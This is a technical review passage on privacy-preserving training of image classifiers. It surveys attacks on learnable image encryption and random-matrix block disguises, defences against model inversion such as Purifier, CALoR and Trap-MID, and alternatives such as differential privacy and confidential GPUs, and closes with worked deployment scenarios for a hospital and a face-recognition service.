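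$$\text{visual privacy} = 1 - \text{accuracy of the examiner on the disguised images}$$

With ten equally common classes, an examiner that learns nothing from the images is right 10% of the time, so the ideal score is about 0.9 rather than 1.

Visual privacy dropped noticeably for the digits when a single matrix covered the whole image. Shuffling the blocks raised it for the digits but made little difference for photographs and faces. These results are useful as a warning, because a disguise has clearly failed if an examiner trained only on ordinary images can classify the disguised ones.

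The examiner's failure is much weaker evidence, because networks often fail on images that people find easy. A network that has only seen white digits on black may misread black digits on white. The same problem arises when researchers use an examiner to judge an attack. If the attack recovers every digit with its colors inverted, the examiner might do no better than guessing, even though anyone could read the digits.

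The attacker to worry about is also one who uses a program, not one who just looks at the disguised image. The pixel-based encryption from Kiya's group hides a picture from a casual observer, but a program can make the picture recognisable again with one simple operation per pixel.

### Attacks on learnable image encryption

The scheme turns a random selection of colour values into their negatives, so 57 might become 198. In *Attacks on Image Encryption Schemes for Privacy-Preserving Deep Neural Networks*, Chang and Case (2020) found an operation that cancels the effect of this random choice. It turns every value of 128 or more, which starts with a 1 in eight-bit binary, into its negative. The result is 57 whether the owner left 57 alone or changed it to 198.

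This makes bright areas dark, since an original pixel value of 200 always comes out as 55. But neighbouring pixel values usually start with the same binary digit, so most edges survive and the objects are recognisable. The attack needs no original images and works even when the owner uses a different key for every image. It would fail on a picture in pure black and white, because every pixel would come out the same colour.

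Chang and Case also describe a more careful version that restores more of the colour. A pixel's red, green and blue values have eight possible combinations of negatives and six possible orders, which gives 48 options. The attacker tries them all and keeps the one closest to a neighbouring pixel already restored. For the first pixel, the attacker can try all 48 and look through the resulting pictures.

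If the owner uses one key for all images and the attacker can get an image of their choice encrypted, that one image is enough to undo the pixel-based scheme completely. The attacker gives every pixel the same three distinct color values, such as 10, 20 and 30, and reads from the result which values moved and which were inverted.

Tanaka's scheme can also be broken with chosen images. Chang and Case use one small image for each pixel position in a block, or 16 for the usual 4 × 4 blocks. They also show how to mark up to 42 pixels at once, which would reduce this to one image. They left out the step that splits each value into two halves because they couldn't match it to Tanaka's code. With that step, three images should be enough. Each half-value has only 16 levels, which form eight pairs of a level and its negative, so three images give 8³ = 512 different labels for the 96 half-values in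 a block.

Chang and Case had no attack on Tanaka's scheme that worked from encrypted images alone. Sirichotedumrong and Kiya (2020) tested one that uses a GAN in *Visual Security Evaluation of Learnable Image Encryption Methods against Ciphertext-only Attacks*. They encrypted half of a set of photographs, and the generator learned to turn these encrypted images into pictures that the discriminator couldn't distinguish from the other half. The attacker never saw an original together with its encrypted version. A cloud provider with public images of the right kind is in the same position.

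They measured the results by structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for two identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For comparison, they also tried the attack based on the first binary digit and a network trained on known pairs:

| Encryption | First binary digit | GAN, no known pairs | Network trained on known pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-based, one key | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Pixel-based, a key for each image | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
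| Tanaka | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| GAN-based transformation | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.74 |

Tanaka's scheme has about 10¹⁷⁹ possible keys, yet the GAN recovered images with an average similarity of 0.72 without finding the key. This is the clearest evidence that the number of possible keys is a poor measure of safety. The last row shows the group's own replacement, a network that learns to hide the picture. It resisted the GAN but not the network trained on pairs. Sirichotedumrong and Kiya argue that an attacker couldn't get such pairs because the owner keeps the network's weights secret, but pairs can leak even if the weights stay secret.

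A low SSIM doesn't prove that a disguise is safe, and neither does an examiner's failure. In the first two rows, Sirichotedumrong and Kiya judged that the GAN had recovered visible content, even though the scores were only 0.27 and 0.15.

*Generative Model-Based Attack on Learnable Image Encryption for Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning* (2023) reports better reconstructions than earlier attacks, especially for encryption-then-compression images. It concludes that learnable encryption is vulnerable if the attacker knows the algorithm, and an owner should always assume the attacker does.

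None of these experiments used RMT, which should be harder for a GAN to undo than Tanaka's scheme. That scheme uses the same key for every block, so one 96 × 96 image contains 576 examples of the same transformation. With RMT, an image gives only one example for each matrix, so the attacker would need a large collection of images and a network with separate weights for each block position. *Secure-by-Disguise* lists attacks with modern generative models as future work.

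### Recovering the matrices from known pairs

Known pairs make RMT much easier to undo. Call the original block X and its disguised version Y, so that Y = RX. If X has an inverse, the attacker can multiply both sides by it and get R. For the block from the earlier example,

$$R = Y X^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} -18 & -20 \\ 26 & 40 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} -0.2 & 0.1 \\ 0.15 & -0.05 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

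The top left entry, for example, is (−18) × (−0.2) + (−20) × 0.15 = 0.6. The attacker can repeat this for every position and then undo the disguise on every other image that uses the same key.

A block has no inverse if its columns are multiples of each other, for example when all its pixels are equal. The attacker then needs another pair with an invertible block at that position. If a block is black in every image, the attacker can't find its matrix but also has nothing to recover there.

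Shuffling the blocks adds little protection against an attacker who has pairs of original and disguised images. Without noise, each disguised block keeps the column lengths of its original, so the attacker can match the blocks by comparing these lengths, using a few more pairs to settle any ties.

With noise, Y = R(X + Δ), and a single block gives only an approximate answer. The attacker can instead use least squares, which finds the matrix that fits all the pairs with the smallest total squared error:

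$$\hat{R} = \Big( \sum_i Y_i X_i^{\top} \Big) \Big( \sum_i X_i X_i^{\top} \Big)^{-1}$$

Noise between 0 and N averages N/2, so the attacker first adds N/2 to every original pixel. The attacker knows that R is orthogonal, so they can replace the estimate of R with the nearest orthogonal matrix. For a 2 × 2 block with pixel values around 100 and noise of up to 25, the error in the angle would typically be about two degrees with one pair and 0.2 degrees with 100 pairs.

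Undoing the matrix then gives X + Δ, the original plus the noise. Noise of up to 25 would make a photograph grainy but still easy to recognise. The noise hides some fine detail but doesn't keep the matrices secret for long.

In 2019, Sharma and Chen left attacks that use known pairs to later work. Their published code from that time has scripts for the examiner and the class-membership attack but none for regression. The 2023 DisguisedNets article introduced the regression attack. According to *Secure-by-Disguise*, the attack partially recovered images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Noise and blocks that are always black could explain why the recovery was only partial.

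### The disputed medical result

*Secure-by-Disguise* reports that the same attack failed on medical images. Rojas and colleagues gave the attacker up to 100 known pairs and used 2 × 2 blocks. An examiner trained on ordinary breast tissue slides classified the reconstructed slides. Its F1 score was about 0.50, no better than guessing, with three pairs or fewer, and fell to about 0.45 with 100 pairs. For segmentation, Dice scores were close to zero with and without noise. Sample reconstructions from 25 pairs showed no recognisable tissue or polyps with 2 × 2 or 8 × 8 blocks.

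They suggest that medical images are harder to recover because they have higher resolution and more complex structure, and that errors may build up as the regression fits a transformation with so many dimensions. They also say the result needs further investigation.

This explanation conflicts with the algebra. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 256 blocks of 2 × 2 pixels, and resizing it to 256 × 256 pixels raises that number to 16,384, but each block still has its own 2 × 2 matrix. The attacker therefore solves 64 times as many small problems, and an error in one doesn't affect the others. With larger blocks, the number of equations still matches the number of unknowns. An 8 × 8 matrix has 64 entries, and one known pair gives 64 equations for them. Complex structure should help the attacker, because varied blocks are more likely to have an inverse than flat ones.

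The drop from 0.50 to 0.45 may only mean that the examiner gave one label more often than the other, so it isn't evidence that more pairs make the attack worse. If the two classes are equally common, an examiner that gives every image the same label has a macro F1 of 0.33. The attack's failure without noise does need explaining, because a few pairs should have revealed the matrices almost exactly.

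Rounding could cause trouble when there are few pairs. Suppose the attacker has only the nearly flat block below, and the owner rounded the disguised values to whole numbers:

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 101 \\ 101 & 101 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Y = \begin{pmatrix} -21 & -20 \\ 141 & 141 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Y X^{-1} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1.0 & -1.2 \\ 0.0 & 1.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The estimate is far from the true matrix, although no disguised value is off by more than half a grey level. But an attacker who knows the matrix is a rotation can compare the angles of the first columns, and would get 53.2 degrees instead of the correct 53.1. With 100 pairs, even plain least squares should average out most of the rounding error, so rounding is unlikely to be the main cause.

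Clipping is a better candidate. If the program saved the disguised images in an ordinary format that doesn't allow negative values, it may have replaced them with zero. In the first example, Y would become

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 26 & 40 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{which gives} \quad \hat{R} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix has no inverse, so the attacker can't use it to undo the disguise, and more pairs wouldn't help. Random matrices make about half of all values negative, so clipping would erase about half of every image. The classifier would lose that information too, which might explain some of the drop in accuracy under RMT. An attacker who noticed the clipping could still recover a good deal. The surviving row of R is correct, and since neighbouring pixels are similar, that row is enough to estimate the brightness of each column.

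The program may also have rescaled each disguised image separately, so that its darkest value became 0 and its brightest 255. A single matrix would then not fit all the pairs. The attacker would also have to estimate a scale and a shift for each image, but could use the thousands of blocks in each image to do so.

Resizing the images before disguising them, as *Secure-by-Disguise* specifies, doesn't harm the attack. If the program resized the disguised images again, the attack would fail, because resizing mixes values from neighbouring blocks.

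Finally, the attack program may contain a mistake. Rojas and colleagues randomly flipped and rotated images during training. If the attack loaded its pairs through the same routine, an original might be upside down compared with its disguised version, and the regression would compare the wrong pixels. The program may also have fitted one regression to the whole image instead of one to each block. That would take at least 65,536 pairs for a greyscale image of 256 × 256 pixels but only 784 for an MNIST digit, which would be consistent with the report that the attack worked better on small images.

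These are only possibilities, but any of the last four would fit the result better than the complexity of medical images does. Rojas and colleagues say that they have released their attack code, so other researchers can check them. A rerun in four steps should settle the question:

1. Fill the blocks with random numbers instead of images, disguise them without noise, and keep the decimals. Estimate the matrices from one pair. They should match the true ones almost exactly, and if they don't, the attack program is at fault.
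2. Do the same with the resized breast tissue slides, using up to ten pairs because some blocks will be flat. Compare the estimated matrices directly with the true ones, so that the result doesn't depend on an examiner.
3. Undo the disguise with the true matrices and run the examiner on the result. It should score as well as it does on ordinary slides. If it doesn't, it is receiving the images in the wrong form, and its scores say nothing about the attack.
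4. Add rounding, clipping, rescaling and noise one at a time to find out which of them stops the attack. Then give the attacker a version of the regression that allows for that step.

The second step is decisive. If the estimated matrices match the true ones, medical images offer no special protection. If clipping or rescaling is the cause, the protection comes from how the program saved the files, and an attacker who knows this can probably get around it. Until someone publishes such a test, an owner who uses RMT without noise should assume that a single leaked pair exposes the key.

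## When another defence is the better choice

A block disguise can hinder a thief who lacks the key or a cloud provider who has no known pairs of original and disguised images. It does not hinder users of a public service, because the front end disguises their pictures for them. Protecting against those users requires a defence that works with ordinary images. If the concern is the cloud provider, the owner can now rent hardware that hides the images without reducing accuracy.

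### Altering the confidence vectors

Some black-box attackers train a second network to invert the classifier. *Defending Against Neural Network Model Inversion Attacks via Data Poisoning* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes how the attacker submits many images, records the confidence vector returned for each, and trains the second network to reconstruct the images from their vectors. Given the vector of a private image, that network produces an approximation of the image. A service can interfere by changing every vector before returning it.

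Purifier, a defence by Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Data Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models by Mitigating Prediction Distinguishability*, makes the vectors of training images look like those of images the model has never seen. It has two parts:

1. A small network, the confidence reformer, learns from the vectors of unseen images and rewrites every vector in their style. It also adds random noise, because the vectors of training images otherwise cluster more tightly.
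2. A label swapper deliberately gives wrong labels for some training images. Models get training images right more often than new ones, and an attacker could use that difference even without seeing any confidences. A nearest-neighbour search helps the swapper to cope with small changes that an attacker makes to an image.

Yang and colleagues designed Purifier mainly against membership inference and tested it on seven datasets. Accuracy fell by less than 0.7% on most datasets. In the inversion tests, Purifier gave the highest reconstruction error of the defences they compared.

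Zhou and colleagues nudge each confidence vector in a direction chosen to spoil the attacker's training, while keeping the top label the same. The classifier therefore makes no additional mistakes, and the owner doesn't have to retrain it. They report that the method outperforms earlier defences.

Both methods change only the answers the model returns, so a thief who has the model's weights can compute the original confidences. Both also leave the top label unchanged for nearly all images, so label-only inversion attacks can still use those labels.

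### Training a model that reveals less

CALoR, the defence by Yu and colleagues, changes the model itself and so also applies to a stolen copy. Its first part, confidence adaptation, uses the fact that inversion attacks push the confidence towards one. After ordinary training, the owner trains the model a little further with the loss

$$L = a\,\hat{y}^{\,b} \log \hat{y}$$

where ŷ is the confidence in the correct class and a and b are positive constants. This loss is lowest at ŷ = exp(−1/b). With b = 10, for example, the training images settle at a confidence of about 0.90, and an attacker who searches for an image with a confidence of 1 goes past them.

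The second part, low-rank compression, narrows the end of the network. A classifier normally computes its scores from hundreds of internal features. CALoR first squeezes those features into a much shorter list, whose length is called the rank, and computes the scores from that. Yu and colleagues measured the effect on a classifier of 530 people from FaceScrub, using compression alone against the IF-GMI attack:

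| Rank | Classifier accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76.2% | 1.4% |
| 20 | 96.1% | 4.4% |
| 30 | 97.1% | 13.0% |
| 100 | 98.5% | 48.2% |
| 512 | 98.6% | 77.8% |

Telling 530 people apart takes only about 20 or 30 numbers, and the rest are mostly useful to the attacker. With both parts in place, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 97.0%, while the success rate of the IF-GMI attack fell from 82% to 10% and that of the PLG-MI attack fell from 100% to 48%.

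The protection was much weaker for a more accurate classifier of larger photographs, where IF-GMI still succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 99% without a defence. Compression alone lowered the attack's success rate to 82%. Adding tanh, a function that CALoR applies to the compressed features, lowered it to 65%, and confidence adaptation accounted for the last four points. Tanh helps because it flattens the gradients that the attacker follows, but an attacker may be able to work around flat gradients with a different loss or step size. Only the reduction from compression therefore looks dependable.

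Yu and colleagues later renamed the method LoFt. When Zhang and colleagues retested it on FaceScrub, the PPA attack's success rate fell from 86% to 25%, and the model lost 1.6 percentage points of accuracy. On CelebA the attack's success rate fell from 73% to 20%, but the model's accuracy dropped from 91.8% to 75.4%. An owner can't assume that the loss on another collection will be as small as on FaceScrub. Trying the method out also takes some effort, because the model has to be retrained or fine-tuned, which the survey *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (2024) names as the main drawback of this family of defences.

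### Trapdoors that mislead the search

Trap-MID, by Liu and Chen, gives the attacker something easier to find than a face. The owner creates a faint pattern k for each class, called a trigger, and blends it into training images:

$$x' = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,k$$

If α is 0.02, a pixel of 100 blended with a trigger value of 200 becomes 102, which nobody would notice. A discriminator, like the one in a GAN, helps make the triggers look natural. The model learns to assign any image containing a class's trigger to that class, whoever the image shows, so an inversion search can reach high confidence by adding the trigger to an arbitrary face. Liu and Chen found signs of the triggers in 79% of the images that PLG-MI reconstructed.

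Accuracy fell from 86.2% to 81.4% on CelebA, and the PLG-MI attack's success rate fell from 96% to 6%. The LOMMA attack still succeeded up to 61% of the time. It trains copies of the model on the model's outputs for ordinary images, which contain no triggers, so the copies don't learn the trapdoors.

Liu and Chen also tried to break their own defence. They gave the attacker the average internal features of triggered images and set the search to avoid them. The attacker's success rate rose to 70% on average but varied widely between trained models, with a standard deviation of 35 points.

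Smith and colleagues attacked Trap-MID without such inside knowledge. They used the changed loss and larger steps that also improved attacks on undefended models. Their success rate on FaceScrub rose from 40% to 87%, which is higher than the standard attack achieves against an undefended model. On CelebA it rose only from 9% to 30%, less than half the rate for an undefended model, so the trapdoors still gave some protection there.

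The same changes to the attack also overcame several other defences. Negative label smoothing, which trains a model to be overconfident, held the standard attack to 10.5% success on FaceScrub, but the adapted attack reached 69%. Against Mixup, the blending technique behind InstaHide, the attack's success rose from 49% to 91%. A month later, Zhang and colleagues recommended Mixup after it cut PPA's success from 86% to 11%, but they ran PPA with its standard loss, so Smith and colleagues' result is the better guide to what a determined attacker could do.

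Smith and colleagues attacked nine defences, and only one withstood the attacks on both face collections, with attack success rates below 6%. It deliberately makes the model easy to fool with tiny changes to an image, and they regard it as a research tool rather than a practical defence. In general, the models that were hardest to fool in this way leaked the most. It is still an open question whether a defence can prevent leaks without making the model easier to fool. Smith and colleagues didn't test Purifier or CALoR, so the good results for those two come from attacks that weren't adapted to them.

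### What these defences do about domain inference

The inversion, membership and attribute attacks in these papers all assume that the attacker knows the domain. Gu and Chen tested GDI and ADI only on disguised and undefended models, so there is no direct evidence on how Purifier, CALoR or Trap-MID affects domain inference. The designs of these defences give little reason to expect that they would help against it.

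Purifier does little against ADI because it makes training images resemble unseen images of the same kind, and a face classifier must still give a more confident prediction for an unseen face than for a shoe. CALoR lowers the model's confidence, but this also makes little difference to ADI. If a model with ten classes gives 0.90 to one class and shares the rest equally, the normalised entropy is about 0.24, and ADI counts an image as recognised when this value is below 0.83.

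Trap-MID barely changes the model's answers to ordinary images, so ADI should work as before. GDI might do worse because it retrains a generator until the model is confident. A generator of digits could learn to add a faint trigger instead of changing its digits, and all the candidate datasets would then look close to the hidden one.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of a computation. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in a single record, and let A be the training procedure, which includes some randomness. A is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

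$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[A(D') \in S]$$

Suppose ε is 1 and an attacker's test wrongly identifies a patient's slide as part of the training set 5% of the time. If the slide is in the set, the test can detect it at most 2.7 × 5%, or about 14%, of the time. This limit holds for every possible test, including ones not yet invented. None of the defences described so far offers such a guarantee. The usual way to achieve a slightly looser guarantee is to limit each image's influence on every training step and add random noise to the total.

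Differential privacy doesn't conceal the domain. It only requires that a model trained with a particular image be hard to tell apart from one trained without it. If an owner removes one face from a collection of 30,000, the other 29,999 still produce a face classifier. Differential privacy also doesn't hide the images from whoever does the training.

Differential privacy also suits some classifiers better than others. The CelebA models in Liu and Chen's tests were trained on about 30 photographs of each person. For a group of 30 records, the factor e^ε becomes e^(30ε), which is about ten trillion when ε is 1 and too large to be a useful limit. The owner could instead treat all of one person's photographs as a single record. But the model would then have to be almost the same with or without that person's photographs, which conflicts with the need to recognise them. A screening classifier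 doesn't have this conflict, because it should work equally well without any particular patient's data.

Differential privacy adds noise, which reduces the model's accuracy. Liu and Chen cite evidence that noise low enough to keep the model useful doesn't stop inversion, and Zhou and colleagues point to a theoretical explanation for this.

### Computing on data the provider can't read

Homomorphic encryption lets a provider calculate with encrypted numbers. In a simple scheme, combining the encrypted versions of 3 and 4 gives an encrypted 7, which only the owner can decrypt. Fully homomorphic schemes also support multiplication, and addition and multiplication are enough to train a network. Good schemes encrypt the same pixel differently each time, so known pairs of original and encrypted values don't reveal the key, although they can with RMT. The security depends on a mathematical problem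 that experts believe is infeasible to solve.

Secure multiparty computation splits the data between two or more providers instead. To share a pixel of 200, the owner might send 73 to one provider and 127 to the other. Either number alone looks random. A second pixel of 50 could become 190 and 116, because sums wrap around at 256. To add the pixels, each provider adds its two shares. One gets 7 and the other gets 243, which give the correct sum of 250. Multiplying two secret numbers requires the providers to exchange messages, and training a network involves an enormous number of multiplications. If the providers pool their shares, they can recover all the data.

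Both methods compute nearly what ordinary training would, approximating steps such as setting negative values to zero, but they are slow. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, call their overhead prohibitive for running large language models. Image classifiers are far smaller, but training has to repeat the calculation many times for every image. The methods might be practical for an owner with a few hundred small images, but the other options are more realistic for larger collections.

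### Confidential computing on GPUs

Trusted hardware keeps data encrypted everywhere except inside protected chips. Gu and Chen set it aside in 2022 because the graphics processors (GPUs) used for training lacked it. Since then, the chipmaker NVIDIA has added a confidential mode to its H100 processors and to the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. A hospital would use it in these steps:

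1. Rent a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the main processor encrypts with keys that the provider never has.
2. Ask the hardware for a signed report of the software it has loaded, a step called attestation, and check the signature against the manufacturer's.
3. If the report is correct, send the encrypted images and the key to open them over a secure connection.
4. Train an ordinary network on the ordinary images, and download the result.

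*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that in September 2025 only Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud offered H100s in this mode, and no cloud yet offered the B100, another Blackwell model. Huang, Zhao and colleagues add Amazon to the providers that rent out confidential machines with GPUs.

Measurements of the slowdown vary widely, and nearly all concern language models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same machine with confidential mode on and off. With it on, training on eight B200s took about 10 to 13% longer with 16-bit numbers and 24% longer with an 8-bit format. All of the extra time came from encrypting traffic between the GPUs. Both researchers work at Confidential.ai, so an independent replication would be useful.

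Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, found a much larger slowdown. They emulated the encryption between GPUs, and training on four GPUs took 8.7 times as long on average. Sending fewer, larger messages reduced this to about three times as long. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that two language models running on a single H100 produced 18% and 21% less text per second.

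A medical image classifier such as ResNet34 fits on one GPU, which avoids the largest overhead. Data must still travel over the encrypted link from the main processor, which carried about 10 gigabytes per second in Asad and Grunseid's tests. A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels takes up about 0.2 megabytes, so the link could deliver some 50,000 images per second, probably many more than the network could train on. Each instruction to the GPU also takes about 12 microseconds longer, so a training step with 1,000 instructions would take at most about 12 milliseconds longer.

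The protection has gaps. *Confidential LLM Inference* points out that the H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other H100s, though the Blackwell generation encrypts both. Huang, Zhao and colleagues note that the usual security model excludes physical attacks, supply-chain tampering and side channels (clues such as timing or power use). A cloud provider houses the machines, so it is better placed than anyone to try a physical attack. Asad and Grunseid measured only speed, not whether the protection holds.

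Attestation also proves only which software is running. If the hospital's own training program writes images to an unencrypted log, the hardware won't prevent it. And the finished model can leak as much through its answers as one trained on an ordinary machine.

### The options side by side

| Threat | Defence | Kind of guarantee | Accuracy cost | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider studies the training images | Confidential GPUs | Trust in the chipmaker; physical attacks and side channels excluded | None | About 10–13% more training time on eight B200s, probably less on one |
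| Provider studies the training images | Homomorphic encryption | Mathematical | Usually small | Very high |
| Provider studies the training images | Multiparty computation | Mathematical, if the providers don't collude | Usually small | Very high, with heavy network traffic |
| Provider studies the training images, or a thief without the key takes the model | RMT disguise | Experimental; fails if pairs leak | Moderate for classification, severe for segmentation | Milliseconds per image |
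| Outsider inverts the model through its answers | Purifier | Experimental | Under 0.7% on most datasets | A small extra network |
| Outsider or thief inverts the model | CALoR | Experimental | 1–2 points on FaceScrub, 16 on CelebA | Some extra training |
| Outsider or thief inverts the model | Trap-MID | Experimental; an adapted attack defeated it on FaceScrub | 2–5 points | Some extra training |
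| Anyone tests whether one record was in the training set | Differential privacy | Mathematical | Often large | Slower training |

Defences in different rows can be combined. For example, a hospital could train with differential privacy, which limits what the finished model reveals, on a confidential GPU, which protects the images during training.

### A hospital that trains in a rented cloud

Suppose a hospital has 20,000 tissue slides and wants a classifier that flags possible cancers. Only its own pathologists will use the model, so the provider is the main threat.

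The hospital should first check whether it needs the cloud. If its own computers can train on all 20,000 slides, it gets a better model without the disguise, and the provider receives nothing.

If the job is too large, a confidential GPU is the better choice. Training that normally takes ten hours might take a little over eleven on one. RMT would save that hour, but in the tests on breast tissue it roughly tripled the number of mistakes. The hospital should choose a Blackwell GPU if one is available, fit the job on a single processor, and release the key to its images only after checking the attestation report. It should then download the model and run it locally, so that outsiders can't query it.

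If the hospital can't get a confidential GPU, for instance because it is only allowed to use a particular national provider, disguising remains the fallback. The hospital should then use large blocks with noise and leave out any slide it has ever published or shared, because each of those could become a known pair. A leaked pair might still expose the whole collection later, and if the hospital can't accept that risk, it shouldn't upload the slides in any form.

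If the hospital later gave the model to other hospitals, many more people would be able to attack it. Differential privacy would then be worth the loss of accuracy, with all of a patient's slides counted as one record.

### A public face-recognition service

Suppose a company lets anyone upload a photograph and tells them which of 1,000 enrolled people it shows. The domain is public, so domain inference doesn't matter. The main threat is a user who reconstructs an enrolled person's face, and disguising doesn't help against users.

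The easiest step is to return only a name, or "no match" when the classifier's confidence is too low. The service can also limit how many photographs each account may submit. Label-only attacks would still work in principle, but they need many queries. If customers need confidence scores, the company can add Purifier or Zhou and colleagues' method without retraining the classifier.

The company also has to consider strangers, because many uploads will show people who aren't enrolled. Zhang and colleagues found that three training-based defences resist inversion partly by making the model sure of itself when it shouldn't be. The attacker's search reaches high confidence early, at a face that looks nothing like the target, and stops improving. An innocent stranger can get the same high confidence. They set each model's threshold so that it accepted 95% of enrolled people, and then showed it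 other faces:

| Defence | Strangers accepted as an enrolled person |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| BiDO | 23% |
| MIDRE | 28% |
| Negative label smoothing | 98% |

With 1,000 strangers a day, negative label smoothing would raise the number of false matches from about 190 to about 980. Its protection is also fragile. Zhang and colleagues softened a defended model's confidences by dividing its scores by a constant, which a thief with the weights could also do, and the attack's success rose from 29% to 84%.

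In case its model is stolen, the company could train it with low-rank compression, trying several ranks on its own photographs and measuring accuracy and how many strangers the model accepts. Before launch, it should attack the trained model with Smith and colleagues' published code, which includes the changed loss and larger steps, and have people compare the reconstructions with the real faces. If these reviewers can still recognise many of the enrolled people, the company should keep the weights on its own servers or on confidential GPUs, and enrol only people who have agreed to that risk.
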